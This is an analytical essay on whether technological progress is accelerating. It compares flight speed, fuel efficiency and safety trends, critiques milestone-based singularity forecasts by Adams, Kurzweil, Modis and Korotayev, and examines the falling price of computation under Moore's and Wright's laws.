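Airlines mostly compete on price, and fuel is one of their largest costs. In *Fuel burn of new commercial jet aircraft*, Hameed and Rutherford (2025) measured gains in fuel efficiency for the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group that argues for stricter efficiency standards. They modelled how much fuel the jets delivered each year would use on typical routes, then divided it by the payload and the distance. The fuel a new jet burned to carry one tonne for one kilometre fell by 43% from 1970 to 2024, or about 1% a year. At that rate, fuel use halves every 67 years.

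The improvement was uneven. Fuel use fell by 3.4% a year in the early 1980s, hardly changed between 1995 and 2004, fell by 3.5% a year from 2015 to 2019 and then rose by 0.4% a year from 2020 to 2024. A second metric, which the UN's aviation agency uses for its emissions standard, covers only cruising flight and depends less on the mix of aircraft sizes. It fell by 0.4% a year over the same last five years. So the direction of recent change depends on the metric, although both suggest very slow progress.

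Physics does not seem to have caused this stall either. A new generation of aircraft has typically burned about 15% less fuel than the one it replaced, so the pace of improvement depends heavily on how often manufacturers launch new types. ICCT's *Aircraft efficiency improvements have stalled, stronger standards needed* (2025) reports six new types a year in the late 1990s and less than one a year after 2020. Hameed and Rutherford cite an earlier estimate that fuel use could fall by up to 2.2% a year if manufacturers adopted every cost-effective technology. The pandemic also disrupted deliveries, and progress resumed after the earlier ten-year lull, so five years without improvement are weak evidence of a lasting limit. But Boeing and Airbus do not plan another all-new airliner before the mid-2030s.

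Safety improved much faster. The MIT statistician Arnold Barnett and a colleague estimated that an airline passenger's risk of death per boarding was 1 in 350,000 in 1968–1977 and 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. The risk roughly halved every nine years, and their figures for the decades in between fit that rate fairly closely.

| Metric | Period | Change | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official speed record | 1976–2026 | none | no growth |
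| Fastest scheduled New York–London flight | 1977–2026 | 3.5 to 7 hours | twice as slow |
| Fuel per tonne-kilometre, new jets | 1970–2024 | down 43% | halves every 67 years |
| Risk of death per boarding | 1968–77 to 2018–22 | down 97% | halves every 9 years |
| Airline passengers per year | 1970–2019 | 310 million to 4.5 billion | doubles every 13 years |

Passenger numbers partly reflect rising incomes, so they measure the spread of flight more than progress in its technology. Cheaper tickets also increased passenger numbers. The average US domestic fare fell by roughly a third after inflation between 1995 and 2024, though that figure leaves out most baggage fees.

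A writer can therefore cite speed to show that flight stagnated, or safety to show steady geometric progress, since safety improved about as quickly after 1970 as top speed did before 1939. Safety also depends on training, air traffic control and crash investigation, so it isn't purely a measure of better machines, though passengers may care about it more than speed. Since 1970, none of these metrics has shown the sustained rise in growth rate that a singularity would need.

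### The sceptics of 1903

People who expect rapid progress in AI often bring up the experts who doubted the Wrights. On 9 October 1903 the *New York Times* published an editorial called "Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly". Two days earlier, a machine built by Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had failed. The Wrights flew 69 days after the editorial (Wikipedia, *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly*).

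IFLScience's *The New York Times said machines wouldn't fly for a million years* is a typical retelling, but the passage it quotes is more guarded than the title. The Times writer supposed that a bird with rudimentary wings might need a thousand years to evolve easy flight, and a bird with no wings ten thousand. On that basis, "it might be assumed" that a working flying machine would take one million to ten million years. The writer meant this estimate sarcastically rather than as a considered forecast.

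The reasoning was still bad, because it used the speed of evolution to predict the speed of engineering. Vinge later used the same comparison to argue for runaway progress. The newspaper kept its view after the October editorial. On 10 December, a week before the Wrights' flight, it advised Langley to stop wasting time and money on airships, according to Futility Closet's *Pie in the Sky* (2011).

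The astronomer Simon Newcomb argued more carefully. *Scientific American*, in *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight*, recalled his claim that "no possible combination of known substances", machines and forces could make a practicable machine for flying long distances. This left room for new discoveries and short hops, but it was still wrong. The Flyer combined wood, cloth and a petrol engine, all familiar, and Harry Atwood flew from St Louis to New York in stages in 1911. According to *They Wouldn't Believe*, an account of how the public received the Wrights, Newcomb's authority was one reason many Americans dismissed reports of their flight.

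The sceptics were right about Langley's machine, but they made the mistake of judging a whole field by its most prominent failure. Pessimists Archive's *When the Wright Brothers Proved the NYtimes Wrong* concedes that the machine was a fiasco and that it barely flew even after another aviator had redesigned it years later.

Enthusiasts made mistakes too. A writer in Early Aviators' *The Aeronautic Society of New York* complained that once the first short step had succeeded, "everybody jumped to the conclusion" that the remaining steps were complete, and that hardly anyone had considered that pilots would need to learn to fly. The Wrights, however, underestimated the flying machine. *Another Hope Fading*, an early newspaper item, quotes their view that it would be useful chiefly for war and for reaching inaccessible places, and would not revolutionise transport. Sixty years later the FAA was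 too optimistic when it expected 500 supersonic airliners.

The history of flight contains confident errors of both kinds, and the doubters of 1903 are famous because flight worked. To judge how much weight to give expert doubt, we would also have to count the cases in which doubters were right, which few people collect.

### Other lessons for AI

A second lesson is that a machine need not copy nature. Birds flap their wings to produce both lift and thrust, while the Wrights used fixed wings for lift and propellers for thrust. By analogy, an intelligent machine need not work like a brain. This limited point seems right, and it answers the objection that AI must fail because it isn't built like us. Still, the Wrights got the idea of twisting the wings to control the Flyer partly from watching birds. Birds showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible, but not when people would manage it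 or how fast the machines would improve afterwards.

The Wrights' example also suggests that gains come quickly after a technology crosses a threshold. The first version of a machine is usually poor, which leaves many easy improvements for others to find. Flight fits this pattern, since the records for speed and range both doubled fastest in the first decade or so. But two later thresholds in the same field were not followed by such rapid gains. Supersonic flight began in 1947, but airline service lasted only 27 years and carried a small number of passengers. Five more Moon landings followed the first, and then nobody returned to the surface for over half a century. Besides a first success, rapid gains seem to require cheap improvements and someone willing to keep paying for them.

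The causes of the plateau in aircraft speed make it poor evidence against an intelligence explosion, though people who expect AI to slow down cite it. Top speed stopped rising when each further gain cost more than customers or governments would pay, and AI would stall for the same reason only if better models cost more than they were worth. More importantly, a faster aeroplane did almost nothing to help engineers design the next one, whereas an AI system that can do research might help to design its successor.

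Some critics reject such comparisons altogether, because anyone who can choose the technology, period and metric can reach almost any conclusion. One debater cites the Wrights to show that experts are too cautious, and another asks what happened to flying cars. These critics would study the underlying science instead. Measurements of atomic masses, for example, could have shown how much energy a nuclear weapon might release, which no trend in conventional explosives would have revealed. People could have predicted from the physics of drag and heat that flying faster would be expensive, but not the price of oil in 1974, the public's complaints about sonic booms or the size of NASA's budget.

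The best reply to the charge of cherry-picking is to fix the metrics and the definition of a jump first, then examine the curves for many technologies. AI Impacts tried to do roughly this, and the approach makes any single striking case, including the Wrights' flight, count for much less. Some risk of cherry-picking remains. The group went looking for sudden progress, so its sample probably contains more jumps than a random selection of technologies would, and someone still has to decide which of those technologies AI resembles.

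## Lists of milestones and the dates drawn from them

Flight is a single technology, and its speed records levelled off. A milestone list, which gives dates for events judged important, seems to avoid this problem because it covers many fields. If the gaps between events keep shrinking, progress as a whole may be speeding up even while particular technologies slow down. Several writers have calculated when the gaps would shrink to almost nothing.

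### Early laws of acceleration

The American historian Henry Adams made one of the first such calculations. In *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), a chapter of his autobiography, he measured progress by the power that people obtained from coal, which he estimated had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. He also estimated that engines got three to four times more power from each ton of coal in 1900 than in 1840, so the tonnage itself doubled only about every 14 or 15 years. Adams checked his ten-year rate against ocean steamers by starting with the 30,000 horsepower of a 1905 ship and halving it for each decade back to 1835. This gave 234 horsepower, which he thought accurate enough.

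Adams then extended the law far beyond his data. For the eighteenth century he suggested a doubling time of 50 years, or perhaps 25, and thought the choice mattered little once people admitted the acceleration. He expected every American alive in 2000 to know how to control unlimited power. His figures imply that coal output would grow several hundredfold between 1900 and 2024, but it grew only about tenfold. Total energy use, including oil, gas and nuclear power, grew about fifteenfold.

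Adams tried to date the end of the process in an essay of January 1909, printed after his death in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma* (Adams, 1919). He borrowed the idea of a phase from chemistry, where water changes suddenly from ice to liquid to steam, and supposed that human thought changes in the same way. His "Mechanical Phase" ran from 1600, roughly the time of Galileo, to 1900. He assumed that the length of each phase in years is the square root of the length of the one before.

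| Phase | Length in years | End |
|---|---|---|
| Religious | 300² = 90,000 | 1600 |
| Mechanical | 300 | 1900 |
| Electric | √300, or about 17.5 | 1917 |
| Ethereal | √17.5, or about 4 | 1921 |

Adams predicted that thought would reach "the limit of its possibilities" in 1921. He allowed that the Mechanical Phase might last another century, in which case the next two phases would take 20 years and about four and a half years, and the end would come around 2025. He called the difference negligible. The length of the last phase does barely change, but the end date moves by 104 years.

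A worse problem with the arithmetic is that the square root of a length of time depends on the unit. The square root of 300 years is 17.3 years, but 300 years is also 3,600 months, and the square root of that is 60 months, or five years. If Adams had counted in months, the series would have ended in 1905, before he wrote the essay. If he had counted in centuries, the Electric Phase alone would last until 2073. Counted in years, the phases last 300, 17.3, 4.2, 2.0, 1.4 and 1.2 years and approach one year each. Their sum therefore has no limit, and the series stops in 1921 only because Adams named no further phases.

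He offered the scheme as an experiment for physicists to correct. He thought the last phase might lead to control of "cosmic forces" or to an "indefinitely long stationary period". Later writers have disagreed about much the same two outcomes.

The astronomer Gerald Hawkins proposed a tidier series in *Mindsteps to the Cosmos* (1983). A "mindstep" was an irreversible change in how people saw their place in the universe, accompanied by inventions such as writing, printing and the telescope. Hawkins identified five. His equation dated the next three to 2021, 2045 and 2051, and the limit of the series to 2053. The gap shrinks from 24 years to 6, a factor of four, and if it keeps shrinking at that rate, the remaining gaps add up to two years. Unlike Adams's series, this one has a finite-time singularity. But five past steps are very few for estimating its date, and Hawkins did not specify what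 the next step would be. Nothing obvious happened in 2021 to qualify as a mindstep, though a defender could stretch the date to cover the language models that became popular soon afterwards.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

The best-known law of this kind comes from the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, who argues in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that evolution, including the evolution of technology, speeds up because each stage uses the products of the last to create the next. In his account, DNA led to brains, brains led to technology, and technology will lead to machine intelligence. He adds that as an information technology becomes more cost-effective, people invest more in improving it, so the growth rate itself rises.

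Kurzweil says that the power of information technologies doubles about every year, while the rate of "paradigm shifts", or changes in the basic technical approach, doubles every ten years. He concludes from the slower rate that the twenty-first century will have about 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate, or about a thousand times as much as the twentieth century had.

Ten doublings in a century multiply the rate by 1,024. If each decade is counted at its final rate, the century's total is 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024), or 20,460 years of progress at the starting rate, which matches Kurzweil's figure. If the rate rises smoothly instead, the total is about 14,800 years. In both cases, about half of the century's progress comes in its last ten years.

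Kurzweil uses the same rule to correct other people's forecasts. When a Nobel prizewinner said that self-replicating nanomachines were a hundred years away, Kurzweil accepted a hundred years as a fair measure of the work needed, then converted it to 25 calendar years.

A "year of progress" has no unit. A smooth rise in the rate of progress implies nearly 80 years of progress, at the rate of 2000, between 2000 and December 2026. That figure might fit computing but would not fit airliners, and the law gives no method for combining the two.

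This growth is also finite at every date, as Kurzweil himself says. He uses "singularity" to mean a stretch of the curve so steep that it looks vertical to people with unenhanced brains. He argued in 2005 that the world was reaching the "knee of the curve", where growth becomes noticeable and soon explosive. But an exponential curve has no knee, and the place where it seems to bend depends on the scale of the axes. If the vertical axis covers ten times the range, the bend appears about 3.3 doubling times later.

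### The "Countdown to Singularity" chart

Kurzweil's main evidence from the distant past is a chart called "Countdown to Singularity". The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows how much time passed before the next one. Both scales are logarithmic, so each step along an axis multiplies the number of years by ten. The points lie close to a straight line. They run from the origin of life to the personal computer, and include the Cambrian explosion (when most animal body plans appeared), the first mammals, upright walking, spoken language, agriculture, writing, printing, the industrial revolution, the telephone and the computer. The first gap is two billion years, and the last, from the personal computer to the World Wide Web, is 14 years.

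Kurzweil chose these events himself, so he drew a second chart from 15 lists, including ones from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The lists disagree about dates and events, which makes the line thicker, but the trend is the same. Two of the 15 come from the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis, who had merged overlapping events from 13 lists into 28 "canonical milestones". Kurzweil also plotted those milestones, so his charts are not fully independent of each other.

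Neither the aeroplane nor the Moon landing appears on Kurzweil's own list. On Modis's list, the aeroplane belongs to a milestone dated 1900, along with radio, electricity, the car and modern physics. Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, belongs to one dated 1950, along with nuclear energy, the transistor and the structure of DNA. Modis doesn't name the Moon landing. The 66 years from Kitty Hawk to the Moon cover little more than one gap between milestones on this list, so neither the chart nor the flight comparison can be used to confirm the other.

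### Kurzweil's forecasts and their scores

Kurzweil expects computers to pass the Turing test by the end of 2029, meaning that a judge who talks to a machine and a person cannot tell which is which. He expects the singularity in 2045. Both dates depend on his curve for the price of computing, not on the milestone chart. He keeps both dates in his later book, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

Kurzweil also made long lists of predictions for 2009 and 2019 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). One was that people would create most text by dictating it to a computer by 2009. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he reviewed 147 predictions for 2009 and counted 127, or 86%, as correct or essentially correct. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher then at Oxford, asked volunteers to score the predictions for the same year, and their scores split roughly evenly between right and wrong. Armstrong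 thought this was good for forecasts made ten years ahead. The predictions for 2019 scored worse. In *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020), Armstrong reported that 34 volunteers had judged 105 statements and rated more than half clearly false.

We can now check other claims in the 2005 book. James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, had predicted that within 50 years drugs would let people eat as much as they wanted without gaining weight. Kurzweil replied that such drugs would take five to ten years. None had arrived by 2015, and the successful weight-loss drugs of the 2020s work largely by reducing appetite. He also expected devices in the 2020s that could make almost any physical product from cheap raw materials, but no such device exists in late 2026.

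His forecast of effective software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s looks much better. But he expected them to come from scanning the brain and working out how each region functions. Researchers instead trained large artificial neural networks on text and other data, and much of the brain remains poorly understood. He based the timing on measured trends in computing, so its relative accuracy is little evidence for the milestone chart.

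### What the axes build into the chart

The line looks straight partly because of how Kurzweil drew the chart. If an event happened T years ago, the next event on the list must fall between that date and the present, so the gap is shorter than T. An event a thousand years ago has a gap of less than a thousand years, and an event ten years ago has a gap of less than ten. If the gap is usually between a tenth and nine-tenths of T, most points lie within one power of ten of the diagonal where the gap equals T. On a chart that covers nine or ten powers of ten, those points look like a line.

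Compilers include events from billions, millions, thousands and tens of years ago, and this choice alone creates most of the slope. Twenty-eight events spaced evenly over four billion years would form a nearly flat row, but nobody writing a history of everything would accept such a list, because it would have room for at most one event since the dinosaurs died out.

In 2005, the blogger Kevin Drum pointed out in Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* that Kurzweil's chart stopped about 30 years before the present. When he extended the line to the previous month, it put major inventions about a week apart. The chart's axes make a result like this unavoidable, because any event that has already followed one from last month must have come within a month of it.

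Kurzweil replied by email that nobody should extend a chart of this type, since a logarithmic scale of time before the present cannot reach into the future. He wrote that the chart was only meant to show that change had accelerated in the past. He is right about the axis, so the chart can't support a date for the singularity, even though he called it a countdown.

People also know more about recent events, which adds to the effect. Sandberg's warning about this applies to every list here, and Modis raised the same doubt about his own. *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis 2025) quotes a passage that Modis published in 2012 over an editor's "vehement objections". In it, he asked whether there might be no acceleration at all. Someone had told him that Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the Internet, and he wondered whether Thomas Edison, or people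 a thousand years from now, would agree. If events seem less important as they recede, old ones drop off the list and the early gaps grow.

Modis now answers that the most important milestones should be remembered however old they are, and that his forecasts depend mostly on the six latest ones, from the Renaissance onwards, a period in which people are unlikely to have forgotten any. That seems a fair reply about forgetting, but it works less well against the objection that events are grouped unevenly. Kurzweil's list treats the computer, the personal computer and the Web as separate events within about half a century, while agriculture is one event, although it took thousands of years and happened independently on several continents.

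### Korotayev's hyperbola

Supporters can answer that people working independently have found the same pattern. The Russian physicist Alexander Panov compiled a list of 20 "biospheric revolutions" without knowing about Modis's milestones. Korotayev (2018) compares the two lists in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*. Modis and Panov had no sources in common, and most of Panov's were Russian. Only the origin of life, four billion years ago, has more or less the same name and date on both lists. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis lists ten events and Panov seven, and few match.

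Andrey Korotayev, a social scientist in Moscow, turned each gap between milestones into a rate, y, by dividing one by its length in years. He then looked for the end date that gave the best fit, with x as the number of years left until that date.

| List | Best-fitting equation | End date | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modis, as used by Kurzweil | y = 2.054 / x^1.003 | 2029 | 0.999 |
| Panov | y = 1.886 / x^1.01 | 2027 | 0.999 |

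R² is the share of the variation that a curve accounts for, so 1 is a perfect fit. Both exponents are so close to 1 that the equation is roughly y = 2/(t* − t), where t* is the end date and t is the current year. This is hyperbolic growth with B = 1, so when the rate doubles, it grows four times as fast. The wait for the next milestone is about half of the time left before the end date. Milestones come about once in a thousand years when the end date is two thousand years away, and about once a century when it is two hundred years away.

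Korotayev (2025), in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, also fits an exponential curve to Modis's milestones, gets an R² of only 0.28, and therefore says that Kurzweil was wrong to call the pattern exponential. The disagreement is partly about whether the horizontal axis counts milestones or years. If each gap between milestones is half as long as the last, the rate doubles with every milestone, which is exponential growth when we count milestones. But the gaps add up to a finite number of years, so the same growth is hyperbolic when we count years.

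Kurzweil's claim that the rate doubles every ten years matches this curve only briefly. In Korotayev's equation, the doubling time is half the time left before the singularity, so it was about 65 years in 1900 and 12 years in 2005.

An R² of 0.999 is weaker evidence than it seems, because this kind of data easily produces high values. If each milestone had come at a completely random point between the previous one and the end date, the gaps would still range from billions of years to decades. That range would be so much larger than the random variation that R² would be about 0.97.

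The actual lists are more regular than that. Some of the regularity in Modis's list may come from his method, which groups events into periods that get geometrically longer going back in time. The groups therefore tend to fall at fairly even steps on a logarithmic scale. This can't explain the regularity of Panov's list. Still, if two compilers can choose mostly different events and get the same curve, the curve may depend more on how people space such lists than on the events.

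The end date is much less certain than the fit. Moving it from 2029 to 2129 changes the time left after the invention of agriculture by less than 1%, but more than doubles the time left after 1950. The date therefore depends almost entirely on the last few milestones, which give different dates. With the constant held at 2.054, the end date is 2106 when calculated from the gap after the printing press, 2032 from the gap after the steam engine, 2003 from the gap after 1900, and 2042 from the gap after 1950. The date also depends on the method, since Panov calculated 2004 and Korotayev gets 2027 from the same list.

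| Author | Year of calculation | End date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 1909 | 1921 | 12 |
| Hawkins | 1983 | 2053 | 70 |
| Panov | 2003 | 2004 | 1 |
| Korotayev, from Modis's list | 2018 | 2029 | 11 |

All four end dates fall within a lifetime of when they were calculated. We would expect this if the events on a list cluster near the time it was compiled, whether that was 1909 or 2018.

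Korotayev reads his equation's end date, 2029, as a turning point after which change slows down, not as a date when anything becomes infinite. Taken literally, the equation would put new milestones after the Internet in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026, with infinitely many more before 2029. His main reason for expecting a slowdown is that world population followed almost the same equation, with an end date in late 2026, and had already stopped following it by the early 1970s. He thinks the slowdown in overall development has also begun.

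This is a reasonable argument that the hyperbola must fail somewhere, since no real quantity can follow it to infinity. But growth could also become steadily exponential after the break, and population is weak evidence about which change to expect in technology. Korotayev also has "lots of complaints" about how Modis and Panov selected and dated their milestones, and he took the lists seriously only after seeing how well the curve fit them. *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History* (Korotayev 2024) describes a pattern that slows rather than accelerating in the first few billion years of the universe.

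### Modis's bell curve

Modis started from the same milestones as Kurzweil but reached the opposite forecast. In 2002 he predicted that the rate of change would soon stop accelerating and then fall, as he recalls in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, and he repeated the prediction in Modis (2012). In *The Singularity Myth* (Modis, 2005), he also criticises Kurzweil for failing to define terms precisely, check data carefully and estimate uncertainties.

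Modis defines the importance of a milestone as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one. He then assumes that all the milestones are equally important, so the complexity each one adds is I/ΔT, where I is a constant and ΔT is the gap. This "complexity" is calculated from the dates alone and, apart from the constant, is the inverse of the gap, which Korotayev calls a rate.

Modis plots these values against the milestone's number (1, 2, 3 and so on) and fits a bell-shaped curve, which is the growth rate of a logistic curve. *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2022) compares the bell-shaped curve with an exponential fitted to the same values. The two curves give these dates for the five milestones after the Internet.

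| Milestone | Bell curve | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2033 | 2009 |
| 30 | 2078 | 2015 |
| 31 | 2146 | 2018 |
| 32 | 2270 | 2020 |
| 33 | 2515 | 2021 |

According to Modis, both curves fit the data about equally well, except that the exponential overshoots the latest value. The last three gaps on the list are 123, 50 and 45 years. The fall from 123 to 50 is what rapid exponential growth would produce, and only the small fall from 50 to 45 suggests a slowdown. The choice between infinitely fast change in about 2021 and five centuries of slower and slower change therefore depends largely on one gap.

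The other milestones can't show which forecast is right, however many there are, because the early part of a logistic curve looks exponential. Modis finds that his data begin to depart from an exponential only after the 23rd of the 28 milestones, so an excellent fit to the first 23 supports both forecasts equally.

The crucial gap also depends on how the compiler groups recent events, because splitting them into more milestones makes change look faster. Modis groups the transistor, nuclear energy and DNA at 1950, and the Internet and the sequencing of the human genome at 1995. Kurzweil lists the computer and the personal computer separately, with a gap of only 14 years between the personal computer and the Web.

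Modis argued that history had supported the bell curve, because none of the five milestones that the exponential predicted had appeared. This counts against extending the exponential if we accept his judgement of what qualifies as a milestone. Someone who included smartphones, social media or gene editing could disagree.

Modis has since counted AI as a new milestone and dated it to 2023, ten years earlier than his bell-curve forecast. The revised list has 14 milestones, starting with the domestication of fire. It draws on 128 events, including 25 that ChatGPT supplied and Modis checked and edited. He calculates the statistical error in the dates but does not estimate systematic errors, such as a bias towards recent events.

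The gaps since the industrial revolution are now 103, 46, 46 and 28 years. No gap on the revised list is longer than the one before it, so the slowdown that Modis forecasts is an extrapolation from the bell shape of his curve. That curve puts the next three milestones around 2050 to 2052, 2085 to 2092 and 2142 to 2163.

If AI were dated to 2012 instead of 2023, Modis's method would make change look as if it were still accelerating. Modis uses the year when society began to feel a milestone's effects, which makes 2023 a sensible choice. But many researchers date the current wave of AI to 2012, when a neural network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. With that date, the gap between the Internet and AI would be 17 years, and the Internet's complexity value would be about 1.6 times the peak of the fitted curve.

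Modis also has a physical argument for the bell shape. Cream resting on coffee is easy to describe, and so is a uniform mixture, but the swirls in between are complicated. He suggests that human societies go through a similar peak of complexity. A cup of coffee, however, can settle into a uniform state because little disturbs it, while the Earth constantly receives energy from the Sun. Modis himself describes the world as an open system. The comparison might give a reason to expect a peak at some point, but not specifically in the 2020s.

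In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (May 2026), Modis keeps the 14 milestones and the forecast for about 2050. He expects a cluster of advances in bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing, which should add less complexity than AI did but more than nuclear energy, DNA and the transistor combined. He is more cautious than in his earlier work, presenting the milestones as a rough indicator and leaving open whether the acceleration will continue, level off or reverse.

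A new milestone comparable to AI well before 2050 would contradict this forecast. But the most likely candidates may be later advances in AI itself. If Modis counts them as part of the 2023 milestone, the gap after it will keep growing and his curve may still fit. Another compiler could count them as separate milestones and find the gaps shrinking faster than ever over the same years.

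## Computing and other technologies measured over decades

Milestone lists depend on someone's judgement of which events mattered. Prices and speeds are easier to check, and the price of computation is the best evidence for geometric growth in technology. Kurzweil based his dates of 2029 and 2045 on that price curve.

### The price of computation since 1850

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, the Yale economist William Nordhaus (2007) compared 253 devices, from the abacus to the personal computer, with a person calculating by hand. A person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80 seconds has one unit of computing power. Nordhaus found that the inflation-adjusted price of a unit fell by a factor of about seven trillion between 1850 and 2006. The price halved nearly 43 times, or once every 3.7 years on average. By comparison, the official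 air speed record has doubled only about six times since 1903.

The average hides a sharp break. Nordhaus fitted a trend whose slope could change every ten years from 1945.

| Period | Fall in price per year | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|
| 1850–1945 | 0.6% | over 100 years |
| 1945–1955 | 36% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 35% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 30% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 19% | 3.2 years |
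| 1985–1995 | 52% | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 46% | 1.1 years |

Before the Second World War the best machines were only 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, and the fall in price up to 1945 is too small to distinguish from zero. Nordhaus dates the break in the trend to about 1944, though the figures before 1945 have large errors. Because almost all the gain came after the break, the long-run average depends on the starting year. *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus 2002), an earlier version of the study, started in 1900 and put growth in computing per dollar at 30% to 35% a year. Starting in 1850 gives about 21%.

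Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, plotted computing speed per dollar for 49 well-known machines. He reported that it doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by about 2000. He called this double exponential growth.

The two series disagree most about the early years. Kurzweil's doubling every three years from 1910 to 1950 multiplies performance about 10,000-fold, whereas Nordhaus's fitted trend gives only about 12-fold over the same period. This is probably partly because Kurzweil chose famous machines, which tended to outperform the ordinary calculators that offices bought. The difference matters because Kurzweil's series looks like a steady acceleration that might continue, while Nordhaus's looks like one large jump followed by growth that stayed fast but varied in rate.

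Kurzweil also expresses the feedback behind his law of accelerating returns as an equation. If W is the knowledge of how to build computers and N is the spending on computing, his model amounts to dW/dt = kNW, where k is a constant. The growth rate of W is then kN, which rises only while spending rises. If spending levelled off, W would grow exponentially at a constant rate.

Kurzweil's fitted equation gives a doubling time of about four years in 1900, 14 months in 2000 and 11 months in 2023. He forecast that $1,000 would buy 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, his estimate for a human brain, by around 2023. *Super exponential versus exponential growth in compute price*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds an AMD graphics card from that year to his chart and argues that the trend has continued with essentially no slowdown. The card cost $269 and could in theory perform about 21.5 trillion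 operations per second, so $1,000 bought roughly 8 × 10^13. That is far more than in 2000 but less than a hundredth of Kurzweil's forecast. Less precise arithmetic, which is often good enough for neural networks, raises the figure, but it still falls short of the forecast.

### From relays to chips

Some people expect the growth to stop. Kurzweil replies that it has already outlasted several technologies. He counts five "paradigms", starting with electromechanical calculators. Next came relays, which are switches moved by an electromagnet, so the moving part limits their speed. Valves, or vacuum tubes, have no moving parts but are bulky, hot and apt to burn out. Transistors do the same job in a small piece of solid material, and integrated circuits put many transistors on one chip. Kurzweil argues that each paradigm follows an S-curve and that a new one takes over as the old one nears its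 limit, so computing as a whole keeps growing exponentially.

The order is right, but the timing fits less well. In Nordhaus's data, relay computers run from 1939 to 1944, valves from 1942 to 1961, transistors from 1956 to 1979, and microprocessors (whole processors on a single chip) from 1971. Valves displaced relays within a few years because they were much faster, not because engineers had got everything they could out of relays. Transistors entered computers while the price of computation was still halving every 20 months or so. The slowest decade after the war came just after the microprocessor arrived, and Nordhaus left the slowdown unexplained.

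In computing, a better switch was usually available before the old one reached its limit. This owed as much to luck as to any law. In crewed spaceflight, by contrast, nothing has yet replaced the chemical rockets used in the 1960s.

Moore's law, in its original sense, applies only to the fifth paradigm. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling every year. He subsequently revised his forecast to a doubling about every two years. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019, when transistors would be only a few atoms wide. He thought three-dimensional circuits would come next, perhaps made from carbon nanotubes.

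Growth in chip density has slowed but not stopped. Nvidia's P100, an AI chip from 2016, had 15.3 billion transistors on 610 square millimetres of silicon. The B200 of 2024 has 104 billion on each of two pieces of roughly 800 square millimetres. Density doubled about every three and a half years, and Nvidia got much of the remaining increase in transistors per chip by joining two pieces. Manufacturers have also made use of the third dimension by stacking memory chips. But the processors of 2026 are still made of silicon, and no sixth paradigm has replaced them.

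The price of computing has improved more than transistor density. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, accounted for new types of chip and cloud computing, and found that the cost of computation was still falling rapidly, though more slowly since the mid-2010s. For AI chips, the research group Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar rose by about 49% a year (plausible range 36% to 66%) from early 2023 to the end of 2025, which means it doubled about every 21 months. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did at launch, after adjusting for inflation, but the increase in performance between the two chips is larger than the increase in price.

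Some of this gain comes from calculating with fewer digits. Epoch partly corrects for this by counting "bit-operations", so an operation on 16-bit numbers counts twice as much as one on 8-bit numbers. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) counts only 32-bit operations, which makes chip generations easier to compare but leaves out the faster formats that AI developers mostly use. Cheaper chips are only a small part of why AI has become cheaper. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of reaching a given score on AI tests fell by a factor of five to ten per year.

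Computing per dollar has doubled about every one to three years for eighty years, which no flight record comes close to matching. But a doubling time of 21 months is slightly longer than the 18 months or so of the decade after 1945, though the comparison is rough because the measures differ. Still, Kurzweil's equation would put the doubling time below 11 months by now, and the acceleration he saw in the late twentieth century seems to have ended.

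### Moore's law and Wright's law

Researchers also use "Moore's law" for any technology whose cost falls by a constant percentage per year. The cost after t years is C = C0·e^(−mt), where C0 is the initial cost and m is the rate of improvement. The formula does not include how much anyone produces or spends.

Wright's law relates the cost of a technology to how much of it has been produced. Theodore Wright, an American aeronautical engineer and no relation to the brothers, reported in 1936 that the cost of building an aeroplane fell as a factory built more of them. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out that he studied only improvements in manufacturing a fixed design. Later researchers extended the rule to whole industries. The cost of a unit is C = C1·x^(−w), where x is the total number of units made so far, C1 is the cost of the first unit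 and w measures the speed of learning. Every doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−w).

Suppose a firm has made 1,000 units, the latest one cost $100, and each doubling of total output cuts the unit cost by 20% (so w is about 0.32). The cost is $80 at 2,000 units, $64 at 4,000 and $51 at 8,000. If total output doubles every two years, the firm reaches 8,000 units in six years and the cost falls by a steady 10.6% a year, so the law based on total output and the law based on time both fit perfectly.

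Moore's law and Wright's law predict different costs when production growth changes. If the firm stops expanding after the sixth year and makes a constant 2,800 or so units a year, Moore's law still predicts that the cost will fall by 10.6% a year, to about $13 after another 12 years. Wright's law predicts a cost of about $30 at that point, because each doubling of total production now takes longer than the last.

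Whether Moore's law or Wright's law is right affects any argument from past trends. Under Moore's law, progress comes with time, but under Wright's law, cost falls at a steady exponential rate only as long as production grows exponentially, and a faster fall requires production to grow faster still.

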